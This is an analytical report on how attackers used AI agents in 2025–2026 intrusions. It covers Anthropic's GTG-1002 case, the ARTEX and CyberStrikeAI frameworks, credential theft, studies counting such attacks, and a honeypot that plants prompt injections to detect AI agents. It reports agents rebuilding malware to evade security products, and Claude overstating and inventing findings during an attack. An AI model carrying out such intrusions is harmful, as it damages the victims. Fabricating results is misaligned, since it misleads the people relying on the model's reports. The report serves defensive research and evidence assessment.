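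Attacks that run by themselves are older than language models. In 1988 the Morris worm copied itself to thousands of computers by repeating steps its author had written. An AI agent can also deal with surprises. If a login fails, it can read the error message, work out a likely reason and try something else, which used to require a person.

Intrusions that use AI fall into roughly four degrees of autonomy, depending on who chose the targets, who carried out the steps and who approved the theft.

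| Degree | Who chooses the targets | Who carries out the steps | Who approves the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | A person | A person, with code or advice from a model | A person |
| Directed | A person | A model, with a person setting each task | A person |
| Supervised | A person | A model, which works for hours between approvals | A person, at set points |
| Unattended | A person sets the scope, and software picks targets within it | A model | Nobody, because the software takes whatever fits its instructions |

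One operation can include several of these degrees. Anthropic's 2026 cases covered the whole range, from help with writing malware to agents that worked on several victims at once for hours or days. Anthropic also found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

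### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it tracks as GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

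The operators had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to common security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. After a person entered a target, the framework split the attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude and recorded the results so that work could continue over several days.

The framework needed a person's approval to move from studying a target to attacking it, to use stolen credentials on further systems, and to decide which data to take. Anthropic gives an example in which Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit and using it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a victim's database for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

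Anthropic called this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That fairly describes the technical steps, but the operators supervised the operation and could have stopped any of the intrusions at the next approval.

They also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent would find some of these errors itself, such as an invented password that fails when the agent tries it. An invented detail in a summary of stolen documents is much harder to catch, and an intelligence agency would presumably want a person to check for it.

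### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. The company based this estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not publish a formula or explain what it counted as a unit of work.

Claude's share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. An agent may send thousands of requests for each approval a person types, so Claude would have done nearly all the work if it were measured in requests. By working time, Claude's share in Anthropic's two examples would be at least 86%, and 96 to 97% if the operator's shortest times were paired with Claude's shortest. But by number of major decisions, people would have done most of the work. The published figure is probably an informed overall judgement, because none of these simple measures produces it.

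The percentage also leaves out a lot of human work. Somebody designed the framework and picked the 30 organisations, and Anthropic could not see anything the operators did without Claude. Anthropic has evidence that the operators later passed their access to other teams, whose work would also be missing from the percentage. But the percentage does include Claude's work on the many targets where Anthropic did not confirm an intrusion.

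The 80 to 90% figure is decent evidence that a few people could attempt many intrusions at once. It doesn't mean Claude could have completed that much of an intrusion alone, since the framework would have stopped at the first step that needed a person's approval.

Anthropic also corrected the request rate in its online summary, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day after publication, the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The first version had overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds or more. A person couldn't make several requests a second, but an ordinary scanning program could, so the rate alone doesn't prove that Claude was working autonomously, although Anthropic cites it as proof in its full report. Anthropic's record of what Claude did with the answers it received is better evidence.

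### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise with the GTG-1002 report. Without these indicators, other organisations could not search their own logs for the same attackers, and other security companies could not test the claim that a Chinese state group was responsible. Readers had to rely on Anthropic, which sells the model the attackers used and recommended AI for cyber defence in the same report.

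Anthropic may have had less to publish than usual, because the operators relied mostly on widely available tools, which leave few distinctive traces, but it presumably still knew some of the internet addresses they used. It did notify the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

Anthropic's September 2026 report largely addresses the complaint for later cases. It lists indicators for five of its six cyber cases, including attackers' internet addresses, domains and malware names. The exception is GTG-10007, the group that researched flaws in security products. The report adds no indicators for GTG-1002, so the original complaint still applies to that campaign.

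Indicators can confirm that an attacker was there, but an address in a victim's log does not reveal whether a person or a model chose the command. Addresses also go out of date. In a public notice of December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the bureau warns that an address used in an attack may later belong to a harmless service. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term here for AI, including the language models that drive these tools.)

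The FBI also describes behaviour that suggests an agent, such as very quick decisions, rapid changes to a failed request and use of newly discovered credentials. A victim could look for these signs in its own logs, but a well-written script can produce some of them, so outsiders still depend largely on the AI provider to learn how much of the work a model did.

### A Russian operation with several degrees of autonomy

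The Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 automated some parts of its work almost completely. Its agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Other AI workflows registered web domains, sent deceptive emails and watched for people who fell for them. Anthropic says the human operator stepped in mainly to improve the written instructions, called skills, that guided this work.

The actor kept closer control inside victims' networks, where Claude ran commands, collected credentials and copied data, but a person made each targeting decision. By the definitions above, the malware work was close to unattended and the intrusions were directed.

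Anthropic also mentions scheduled jobs that renewed stolen login tokens and copied victims' cloud files with no human involvement. Once someone has written such a job, it may run without a model, as the Morris worm did. An attack described as running "without a human" can therefore include ordinary automation, which attackers have used for decades.

The actor took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this the actor could have done without AI.

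The actor broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their systems to send malware to guests. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. That is good evidence for the hotel attacks, but it doesn't show how the operator and Claude divided the work.

### The ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic counts GTG-50014, its name for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, among its most autonomous cases. An operator gave the AI a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential could open. The AI then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, reported the results and tried again until it had finished. Very often the operator may not have understood those systems, in which case the AI was supplying knowledge as well as labour.

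One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the Microsoft accounts of over 40 organisations. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

These numbers depend more on the supplier than on the agents. A single break-in exposed the 200 customers because the supplier held data for all of them. The tokens came from a store of login sessions, and 2,100 in 34 hours is about one a minute, which an ordinary script could easily exceed. The evidence that agents did the work comes from Anthropic's records, not from the speed.

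Claude seems to have acted with less autonomy in another case, but the attacker reached far more organisations. The attacker broke into a different software supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. Claude helped the attacker understand the supplier's login systems and build tools for copying data in bulk. The number of victims again depended mainly on which supplier the attacker chose.

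Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. CyberScoop repeated the idea in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The claim is plausible for operators who could not have navigated a victim's systems alone. But the ShinyHunters collective was already known for large data thefts, so the affiliates may have had more experience and help than "small actors" suggests.

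### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Mandiant examined a case in which a criminal, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a group of AI agents there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents followed prepared written instructions for scanning other systems and collecting credentials. They fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses. Mandiant's investigators work inside victims' systems, so their evidence does not depend on an AI company's records of its users.

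The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that they belonged to third parties. As with the ShinyHunters tokens, there may be fewer victims than credentials, since one organisation can have many. SiliconANGLE does not say whether the six hours include the original break-in, which came before the agents started.

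When Google published this case in September 2026, it said in the same report that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. Although the six-hour theft ran without an operator, Google evidently did not count it as fully autonomous, probably because the criminal had broken into the first organisation and prepared the instructions.

### Google's November report

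Two months later, Google changed its assessment. Its Threat Intelligence Group published "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" on November 16, and the company announced the report under the even bolder title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The main new evidence was exploit_agent, the framework that turned patches into exploits.

Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the framework, exploit_agent, ran with no person involved. Google directly observed the exposed server and its contents, including stolen data, but that data may have come from conventional scripts rather than exploit_agent. Information about the victims suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

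Google did not say how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked with exploit_agent (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). So there is good evidence that attackers had built an unattended system for attempting break-ins, but much weaker evidence of how often it worked.

People were involved at least in setting up the framework. Its configuration file contained a Russian comment instructing whoever was installing it to enter the model keys "right here, not in the chat". The wording sounds like a chatbot advising its user, so a model may have helped write the framework as well as run it.

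Google's other examples were less autonomous. An attacker used CAIRN, a framework that coordinates several agents, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, another used a modified version of PentAGI, a similar tool, to scan organisations in Asia for flaws, though scanning alone does not establish that anyone got in. Riley says these frameworks automate separate steps of an intrusion. Google also found that agents running without restrictions leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

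Google's announcement also promoted a security product that uses its Gemini models, so the company had a reason to choose a dramatic headline. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, was more measured. Matthews quotes him as saying that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale".

### What attackers' own files show

Attackers sometimes leave their servers open by mistake, as exploit_agent's operator did, and outside researchers can then read an agent's files without help from its provider. In another case, Unit 42 found that an agent had started a file server in its own home folder, which let anyone read its session logs and configuration. The attacker was using the open-source agent Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The logs recorded the agent looking for flaws, fetching published exploits and trying them on targets.

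According to the security company Deepwatch, the agent's own attacks stalled at systems that required a login. The attacker then used the agent's findings to attack by hand, stealing data and gaining remote control of systems. The logs show that the agent did the reconnaissance and a person carried out the break-ins. Someone who saw only the list of victims and the agent on the server might have credited the agent with the break-ins. This case involved one attacker with one set-up, and a stronger model might have got further.

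In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io found another Hermes agent at work through an exposed server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes the agent mapping the ministry's network unsupervised. The server also held scripts containing stolen credentials, so somebody had probably obtained access before the agent began. Mapping a network is what ATT&CK calls discovery, an important but early stage of an attack.

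The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a third server, whose operator reached many victims with fairly ordinary automation. The operation scanned millions of targets for a flaw called React2Shell and exploited it more than 900 times. A pipeline ran the exploits, scored the results and collected secrets. Claude Code and OpenClaw helped the operator run the work, but the operator sorted the access and checked the stolen data. Fewer than one target in a thousand was compromised, which was still enough for a large campaign because scanning takes so little effort.

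### CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but later attackers could download one. Security companies and independent developers had published similar tools for penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to try to break into its systems. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public frameworks like these.

CyberStrikeAI was one of the better-known tools. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it towards the end of September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version about two months later because attackers were using it. By then people had made more than 1,300 copies, and some remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

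The Russian security company Kaspersky found attackers using CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. After breaking in, the attackers used it to get from studying the victim's network to controlling all of it. This is good evidence that the tool can help with the later stages of a real intrusion, which the New York University team's ransomware experiment left out.

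ARTEX spread much further. Its developer released it in the summer of 2026 and said it was for authorised testing. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands. The tool has no model of its own, so it connects to another company's. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have no records of most of this activity.

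According to the FBI, various attackers had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In South Korea, attackers stole roughly 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.

The FBI says ARTEX can run with little human involvement once the operator has set a goal. An operator can still step in, though, and neither the number of people affected nor the three-hour figure shows how often that happened.

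The largest number in the alert is also somewhat uncertain. One version says that a compromise affecting ConnectWise Cloud Backup customers "enabled access to" more than 2,250 downstream customers' systems. The version that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced on November 19 says that it resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to them. The FBI seems to have changed its wording, probably to correct the stronger claim. Attempted sign-ins may have failed, so the 2,250 should not count as confirmed intrusions.

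The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on October 8, after reports of misuse, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The tool kept spreading through copies, translated versions and a paid edition, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). By October 30, intrusions with such tools were common enough that Mandiant published advice on dealing with them, in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Attackers who use ARTEX also put themselves at risk, because a targeted system can run its own code inside the tool, as researchers showed in laboratory tests reported in The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026).

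### Why 8,427 consoles are not 8,427 attacks

The security company Intezer searched records of the public internet from June 1 to November 24, 2026, for ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people control the tool. It found 8,427, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer had removed the code, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

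An exposed console shows that someone installed ARTEX, but not that they attacked anyone. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and authorized testers. Their number probably rose after the reports of misuse, when security companies had reason to study the tool. Intezer also counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counted twice.

The total covers nearly six months, and about 4,200 consoles were online in the last week. The FBI's alert cites other researchers' figure of over 1,600 for early November. That figure is not directly comparable with the six-month total, which counts every console seen over the whole period.

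There could also be more attacks than the consoles Intezer counted, because one operator can use a single console against many organisations and Intezer could not see consoles behind a firewall or on a private network. The count is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of attacks.

The median console stayed reachable for eight days, but some of those with short recorded times were probably still running when the count ended. A console that first appeared in November, for example, could not have been recorded for a full month. The short median therefore may not mean that many people tried ARTEX briefly and gave up.

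The count shows that removing the code did not stop its spread. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. An English translation appeared on the day the original disappeared and quickly became popular, but it can explain only part of the increase, because 80% of the consoles whose language Intezer could identify used Chinese and 19% used English. News coverage of the attacks probably attracted many of the new users, and nobody can say how many there would have been if the developer had left the code online.

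Counting ARTEX attacks would require evidence from the targets. The FBI says some ARTEX traffic contains the tool's name, which gives victims a simple way to recognise it. But attackers can change that label, so a count based on it would mostly cover attackers who left it unchanged.

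## How common is attackers' use of AI, and what can the counts show?

Attackers now use AI routinely, but nobody knows in what share of attacks. To work that out, researchers would need to count all attacks and learn which involved AI, and they can count only the traces they find. The main counts come from accounts that Anthropic banned, published reports, and decoy servers designed to catch AI agents. These counts give very different impressions of how common AI use is. Published cases more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, while the decoys had caught only 14 possible agents in over 16 million interactions by the end of 2025.

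### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed count comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to entries in ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 attack stages in the version of ATT&CK then in use.

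Guru and colleagues included only the banned accounts for which they had enough detail to identify techniques, so the sample probably favours people who used Claude a lot over those caught after a few requests. The study therefore describes well-documented misuse of one company's models and can't show how common such misuse is. It also treats each account as one attacker, although a person can open several accounts and several people can share one.

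Most of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware, and 64.7% wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement between a victim's machines. Some attackers may have preferred to do this without AI, but many probably never got far enough into a network to need it.

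### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the attacker wanted, and the observed or potential impact.

Security specialists traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. An attack needs all three to succeed, so if any is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues instead add the components of their score, so that it still means something when one is missing or unclear. They give the example of a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner intends no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had produced it.

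In the invented cases below, each component is worth up to 10 points, and both results are converted to a scale of 100. Anthropic's real weights may differ.

| Invented case | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Score if added | Score if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner accidentally makes a dangerous exploit | 0 | 9 | 9 | 60 | 0 |
| A criminal builds working malware, with no sign of a victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
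| A thief of moderate skill gets some help and does some damage | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 22 |

Adding is sensible for a company that wants to catch misuse early, because all three cases get the same attention, whereas with multiplication an investigator would see only the thief. But the added score no longer separates an accident from a real theft. Guru and colleagues accept this and say that the scores show how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed, so an account can score fairly high without having harmed anyone.

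### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic presents this as evidence that attackers are becoming more dangerous.

Nearly all of the increase seems to have been from low risk to medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used the first 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts, and fewer than 1% were rated high or critical. The share of accounts above the line between low and medium was between a third and just over half, so that line seems to lie near the middle of the scores. Many accounts are probably close to it, and a small rise in the typical score could move a lot of them across.

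Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could have produced some of the rise. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic uses to rate an attacker's risk. If ARiES also uses that signal, better detection would raise an account's score even if its owner's behavior didn't change.

There is some evidence that attackers' behaviour really changed. Between the two halves, the use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data rose by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of attack tools fell by 12%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so the later accounts' higher scores weren't simply the result of researchers recording more techniques per account. But Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle" and say the most common techniques changed little over the year. Attackers probably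 moved somewhat towards work inside victims' networks, but by much less than the jump from 33.5% to 56.1% suggests.

The 8.6% fall in phishing is too small to show that attackers had moved on to more significant uses of AI, although the law firm Mishcon de Reya took it as a sign of this in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In Verizon's version of the data, phishing still made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a victim's systems, more than any other method.

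### Skill, number of techniques and autonomy

Guru and colleagues found that attackers' technical skill and range of techniques, which security teams often use to judge them, were both poor guides to the ARiES score. The correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Statistically, each accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation in scores. Anthropic reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

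One explanation is that a model can supply the knowledge a beginner lacks. Another is that skilled attackers ask for less help because they need less, which would lower their scores without making them less dangerous. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection. Anthropic concludes that the old signals no longer accurately show how dangerous an attacker is. This conclusion goes beyond the data, because ARiES measures how concerning someone's use of AI is, and the study has no comparable scores from before attackers had these models.

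Lateral movement was a better guide to an account's risk score. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference may come from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement is among the activities they weight most heavily.

GTG-1002, the espionage group that ran Claude through its own framework, was the highest-scoring attacker, with the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out for having an agent link the stages of an attack, and that ATT&CK has no entry for this. The catalogue has entries for stealing passwords and for logging in to another machine, but none for a model doing one after the other without human input. The researchers propose new categories for such behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing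 the idea with MITRE.

An analyst who only counts techniques would miss what was unusual about GTG-1002. But investigators would often struggle to apply the new categories, because they can rarely tell from a victim's logs whether a person or a model chose each step.

### A list of 289 published attacks

Anthropic's study covers a single company's models. The security writer Daniel Miessler has tried to collect cases from everyone. In the autumn of 2026, Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a public list of attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of having used it. The list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), had 289 entries on November 17, drawn from 240 sources. Each entry is meant to be one operation, and each has one of three grades:

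- **Confirmed (146 entries):** the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as provider telemetry or recovered prompts.
- **Strong (110 entries):** a credible security company or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code.
- **Suspected (33 entries):** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or comes from the attacker.

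These grades concern only whether the attackers used AI, not how much damage an attack did or whether AI changed the result.

The list also records how much of the attack the AI carried out.

| Year | Entries | AI assisted a person | AI did some or all of the attack work | Share in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
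| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |
| Total | 289 | 197 | 92 | 32% |

The list describes the AI as running on its own in 25 of those 92 cases and as semi-autonomous in the other 67. "On its own" is probably used loosely. Even in the six-hour credential theft that Mandiant investigated, a person had broken in first.

The list covers more than break-ins. All five entries from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, including a voice clone in a fake kidnapping. The list also includes Sysdig's first LLMjacking case and the Storm-2139 network, where AI was mainly the target. Anyone measuring how often attackers use AI to break into computers would need to remove such entries first.

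### How many of the cases anyone has checked

Of the 289 entries, 201 (70%) have only one independent publisher, 31 are known only through an incident database, and 57 (20%) have two or more independent publishers.

For most of these cases, the public must rely on a single organisation's account. This is true even of many cases with the top grade, "confirmed", which means that an organisation in a position to know has reported the case, not that anyone else has checked it. Only 57 entries have several publishers, so even if all of them were confirmed, 89 of the 146 confirmed entries (61%) would lack a second independent publisher.

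Mistakes are less likely to be discovered when only one publisher reports a finding. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could easily have corrected its first figure for GTG-1002's request rate. A single publisher can still be right, and is often the only one with the records.

Miessler says that the list has missed some cases and got others wrong. Its totals also change from day to day. Miessler's November 18 newsletter gives 286 entries, three fewer than the version of the list dated the day before.

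### What CERT-In published about the payment frauds

A November 2026 warning from CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, shows how hard it can be to grade a case. CERT-In said that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks, financial companies, and technology companies that handle government-linked or supplier payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements, then let the normal payment process send the money. The systems raised no alert because they were working as designed.

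This is good evidence of fraud, since CERT-In describes observed incidents and is well placed to hear from victims. The published evidence of AI use is much weaker. A dishonest employee could change a supplier's record in the same way, and none of the methods CERT-In listed requires AI. The agency didn't name the attackers, give the amount stolen or explain how it knew they had used AI.

CERT-In also reported that its staff had found attackers using AI agent frameworks to study targets, adapt exploits and carry out several tasks at once. But it described this as separate work across companies, government bodies and universities and did not connect it to the payments.

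Other Indian warnings make the connection more plausible. In another advisory, CERT-In said agent tools had cut the time from break-in to final damage from days to a few hours in a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations. Earlier in November, it blamed a group called Crafty Falcon for using ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and similar tools to attack financial companies. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a government body, described unauthorised "multi-crore" transactions (a crore is 10 million) after attackers broke in through unpatched or badly configured servers. These may be the same frauds. However, the centre says some of the money left through payment APIs, which programs use to request transfers, while CERT-In says its cases did not involve direct attacks on payment APIs.

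On the published evidence, AI probably played a part in some of the thefts, but readers have to trust CERT-In for that. Someone compiling a list of such cases could reasonably grade this one "confirmed", because a government agency said AI was involved, or "suspected", because the agency published no evidence for the payment cases themselves.

CERT-In's warnings also differ in kind. In April 2026 it had issued a "high-severity" alert about the abilities of new models such as Claude Mythos and the threats they might bring, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). Counting that alert alongside November's warning would add a forecast to a set of real thefts.

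### Has the number of attacks really grown?

Miessler's list has 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times as many as in 2025. Some of this growth must come from changes in reporting.

People now look for AI in attacks, and they have more reason to publish what they find. In 2023, an investigator who recovered an oddly commented script might not have suspected that a language model wrote it. By 2026, AI companies, security companies and governments were publishing such cases, and the press was eager to cover them. Miessler also built the list in late 2026, when recent reports were probably easier to find than old ones. If an attack in 2026 was twice as likely to be reported as one in 2025, the true number of attacks so far would have risen by only about 11%. No one knows how much reporting has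 really changed, but a doubling seems plausible. The researchers who keep an AI incident tracker at MIT warn that voluntary reporting biases their data and that its trends need checking by other means.

A single large report can also add many cases at once. The list's five entries for February 2024 are all state-linked groups that had used ChatGPT, and they all come from one joint disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft. They make up nearly a fifth of that year's entries. A report can also cover many cases without adding an entry for each. If Anthropic had published a short report on each of its 832 accounts, and Miessler had listed every one, the list would be almost four times as long, but the number of attacks would be the same.

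Other biases make the counts too low. An AI company sees only the misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya points out that more capable attackers may choose an open model or another provider to avoid being watched. Attackers using ARTEX, for example, mostly chose Chinese models. If attackers moved to such models during 2026, American companies' records would miss more of the growth each month.

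Successful attackers are also the least likely to be noticed. Several of the best-documented cases were discovered because an attacker left a server open, and a more careful attacker with the same tools might not be counted at all. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, which could make AI-assisted attacks look clumsier than they are.

The change in the kind of attack is better evidence of real growth than the total. Between 2025 and 2026, entries in which AI only assisted a person rose from 67 to 98 (46%), while those in which AI did attack work rose from 13 to 79, about sixfold. If only the amount of reporting had grown, both groups should have grown at a similar rate. Publishers may have lost interest in cases where someone merely asked a chatbot for a script, which would exaggerate the difference. But a sixfold rise is hard to explain that way alone,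 and it agrees with what investigators found on attackers' own servers. Attacks in which AI does some of the work have almost certainly become more common, though the list can't show by how much.

Security companies' growth figures can be harder to interpret. News Times (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. This figure seems to count all attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in each attack. If a criminal group used a chatbot to write one phishing email, all its other attacks could be counted too.

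### Verizon's breach data

Verizon's annual report can be used as a check from the victims' side. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, collected from almost a hundred organisations, including investigators, insurers and police forces. Breaches are included whether or not anyone suspected AI, so growing interest in AI should affect this collection much less than Miessler's list.

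The breach data classify attacks by method and don't show which attackers used AI. Verizon relied on the Anthropic accounts for that information, so its findings about AI use are a second analysis of Anthropic's data and can't independently confirm those data.

Verizon used the breaches to test whether AI had made a difference. Phishing was the most common AI-assisted way of getting into a victim's systems, so if AI had made it much more effective, it might have started a larger share of breaches. Its share was 16%, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better messages without making them more successful against organisations. It adds that AI may have made fraud against individuals more effective, which its data don't cover. The steady share is only moderate evidence, because phishing could have become more effective while other methods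 grew just as fast.

Exploiting software flaws was the starting point for 31% of breaches, up from 20%, and became the most common way in. It also made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, which Verizon calls concerning. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon goes further and says that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours". The breach figures don't establish that AI caused the increase. Organisations also had more to patch, with a median of 16 flaws from CISA's catalog compared with 11 the year before, and they fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. Verizon had also begun to collect more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, and one campaign that exploits a single flaw can add many breaches to the count.

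Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. For each technique in the Anthropic data, it counted how many malicious programs or attack tools in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So these attackers mostly wanted help with things that criminals already did. The test could not have found a new technique, though, because the data included only techniques already in ATT&CK.

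Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate familiar methods and use them on a larger scale, but warned that this conclusion might be out of date by the time anyone read it. The warning was reasonable, because Verizon's breach data end in October 2025 and 61% of the attacks on Miessler's list date from 2026.

### A honeypot for AI agents

Researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, set up decoy servers to detect attacks by AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes these servers, which accept logins through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. The researchers placed prompt injections in the server's welcome message, files and replies to common commands. A simple attack script would ignore this text, but an AI agent might read it and follow its instructions.

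A person could also follow the instructions, so the researchers measured how quickly each visitor responded. In their own tests, agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o usually responded within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read the text and type an answer. They called a visitor a "potential" agent if it followed the injected instructions and a "confirmed" one if it was also fast enough. One visitor who followed the instructions often paused for more than ten seconds between commands and was probably human.

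In about three months, the decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. By December 2025, the latest date covered on the project's website, the totals were 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. That is about one potential agent for every 1.2 million interactions and one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer operators than detections. Agents didn't become more common in the later data, as another 8.5 million interactions produced only six more potential ones.

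These results are good evidence that AI agents made up a tiny part of the mass attacks on SSH servers up to the end of 2025. But they are a poor measure of how many attackers used agents, because simple scripts try the same servers over and over. One address made more than 156,000 attempts. An attacker with an agent might connect once to a well-chosen target and be counted once among millions.

The decoys could also miss agents. Developers have trained newer models to resist prompt injection, and an agent that ignored the planted text would look like an ordinary script. A model that reasons for longer before each step could follow the text but fail the speed test. The method also can't detect a person who uses AI to write malware and then attacks by hand, as the people behind most of the accounts in Anthropic's study seem to have done. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their decoys cover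 only a small part of the internet and would not attract attackers who pursue better-protected targets.

Many of the agents described in 2026 attacked web applications and cloud systems, so an SSH decoy would not have recorded them. Palisade's figures also end several months before ARTEX came out, so they can't show whether agents became more common in the year when most of the published attacks took place.
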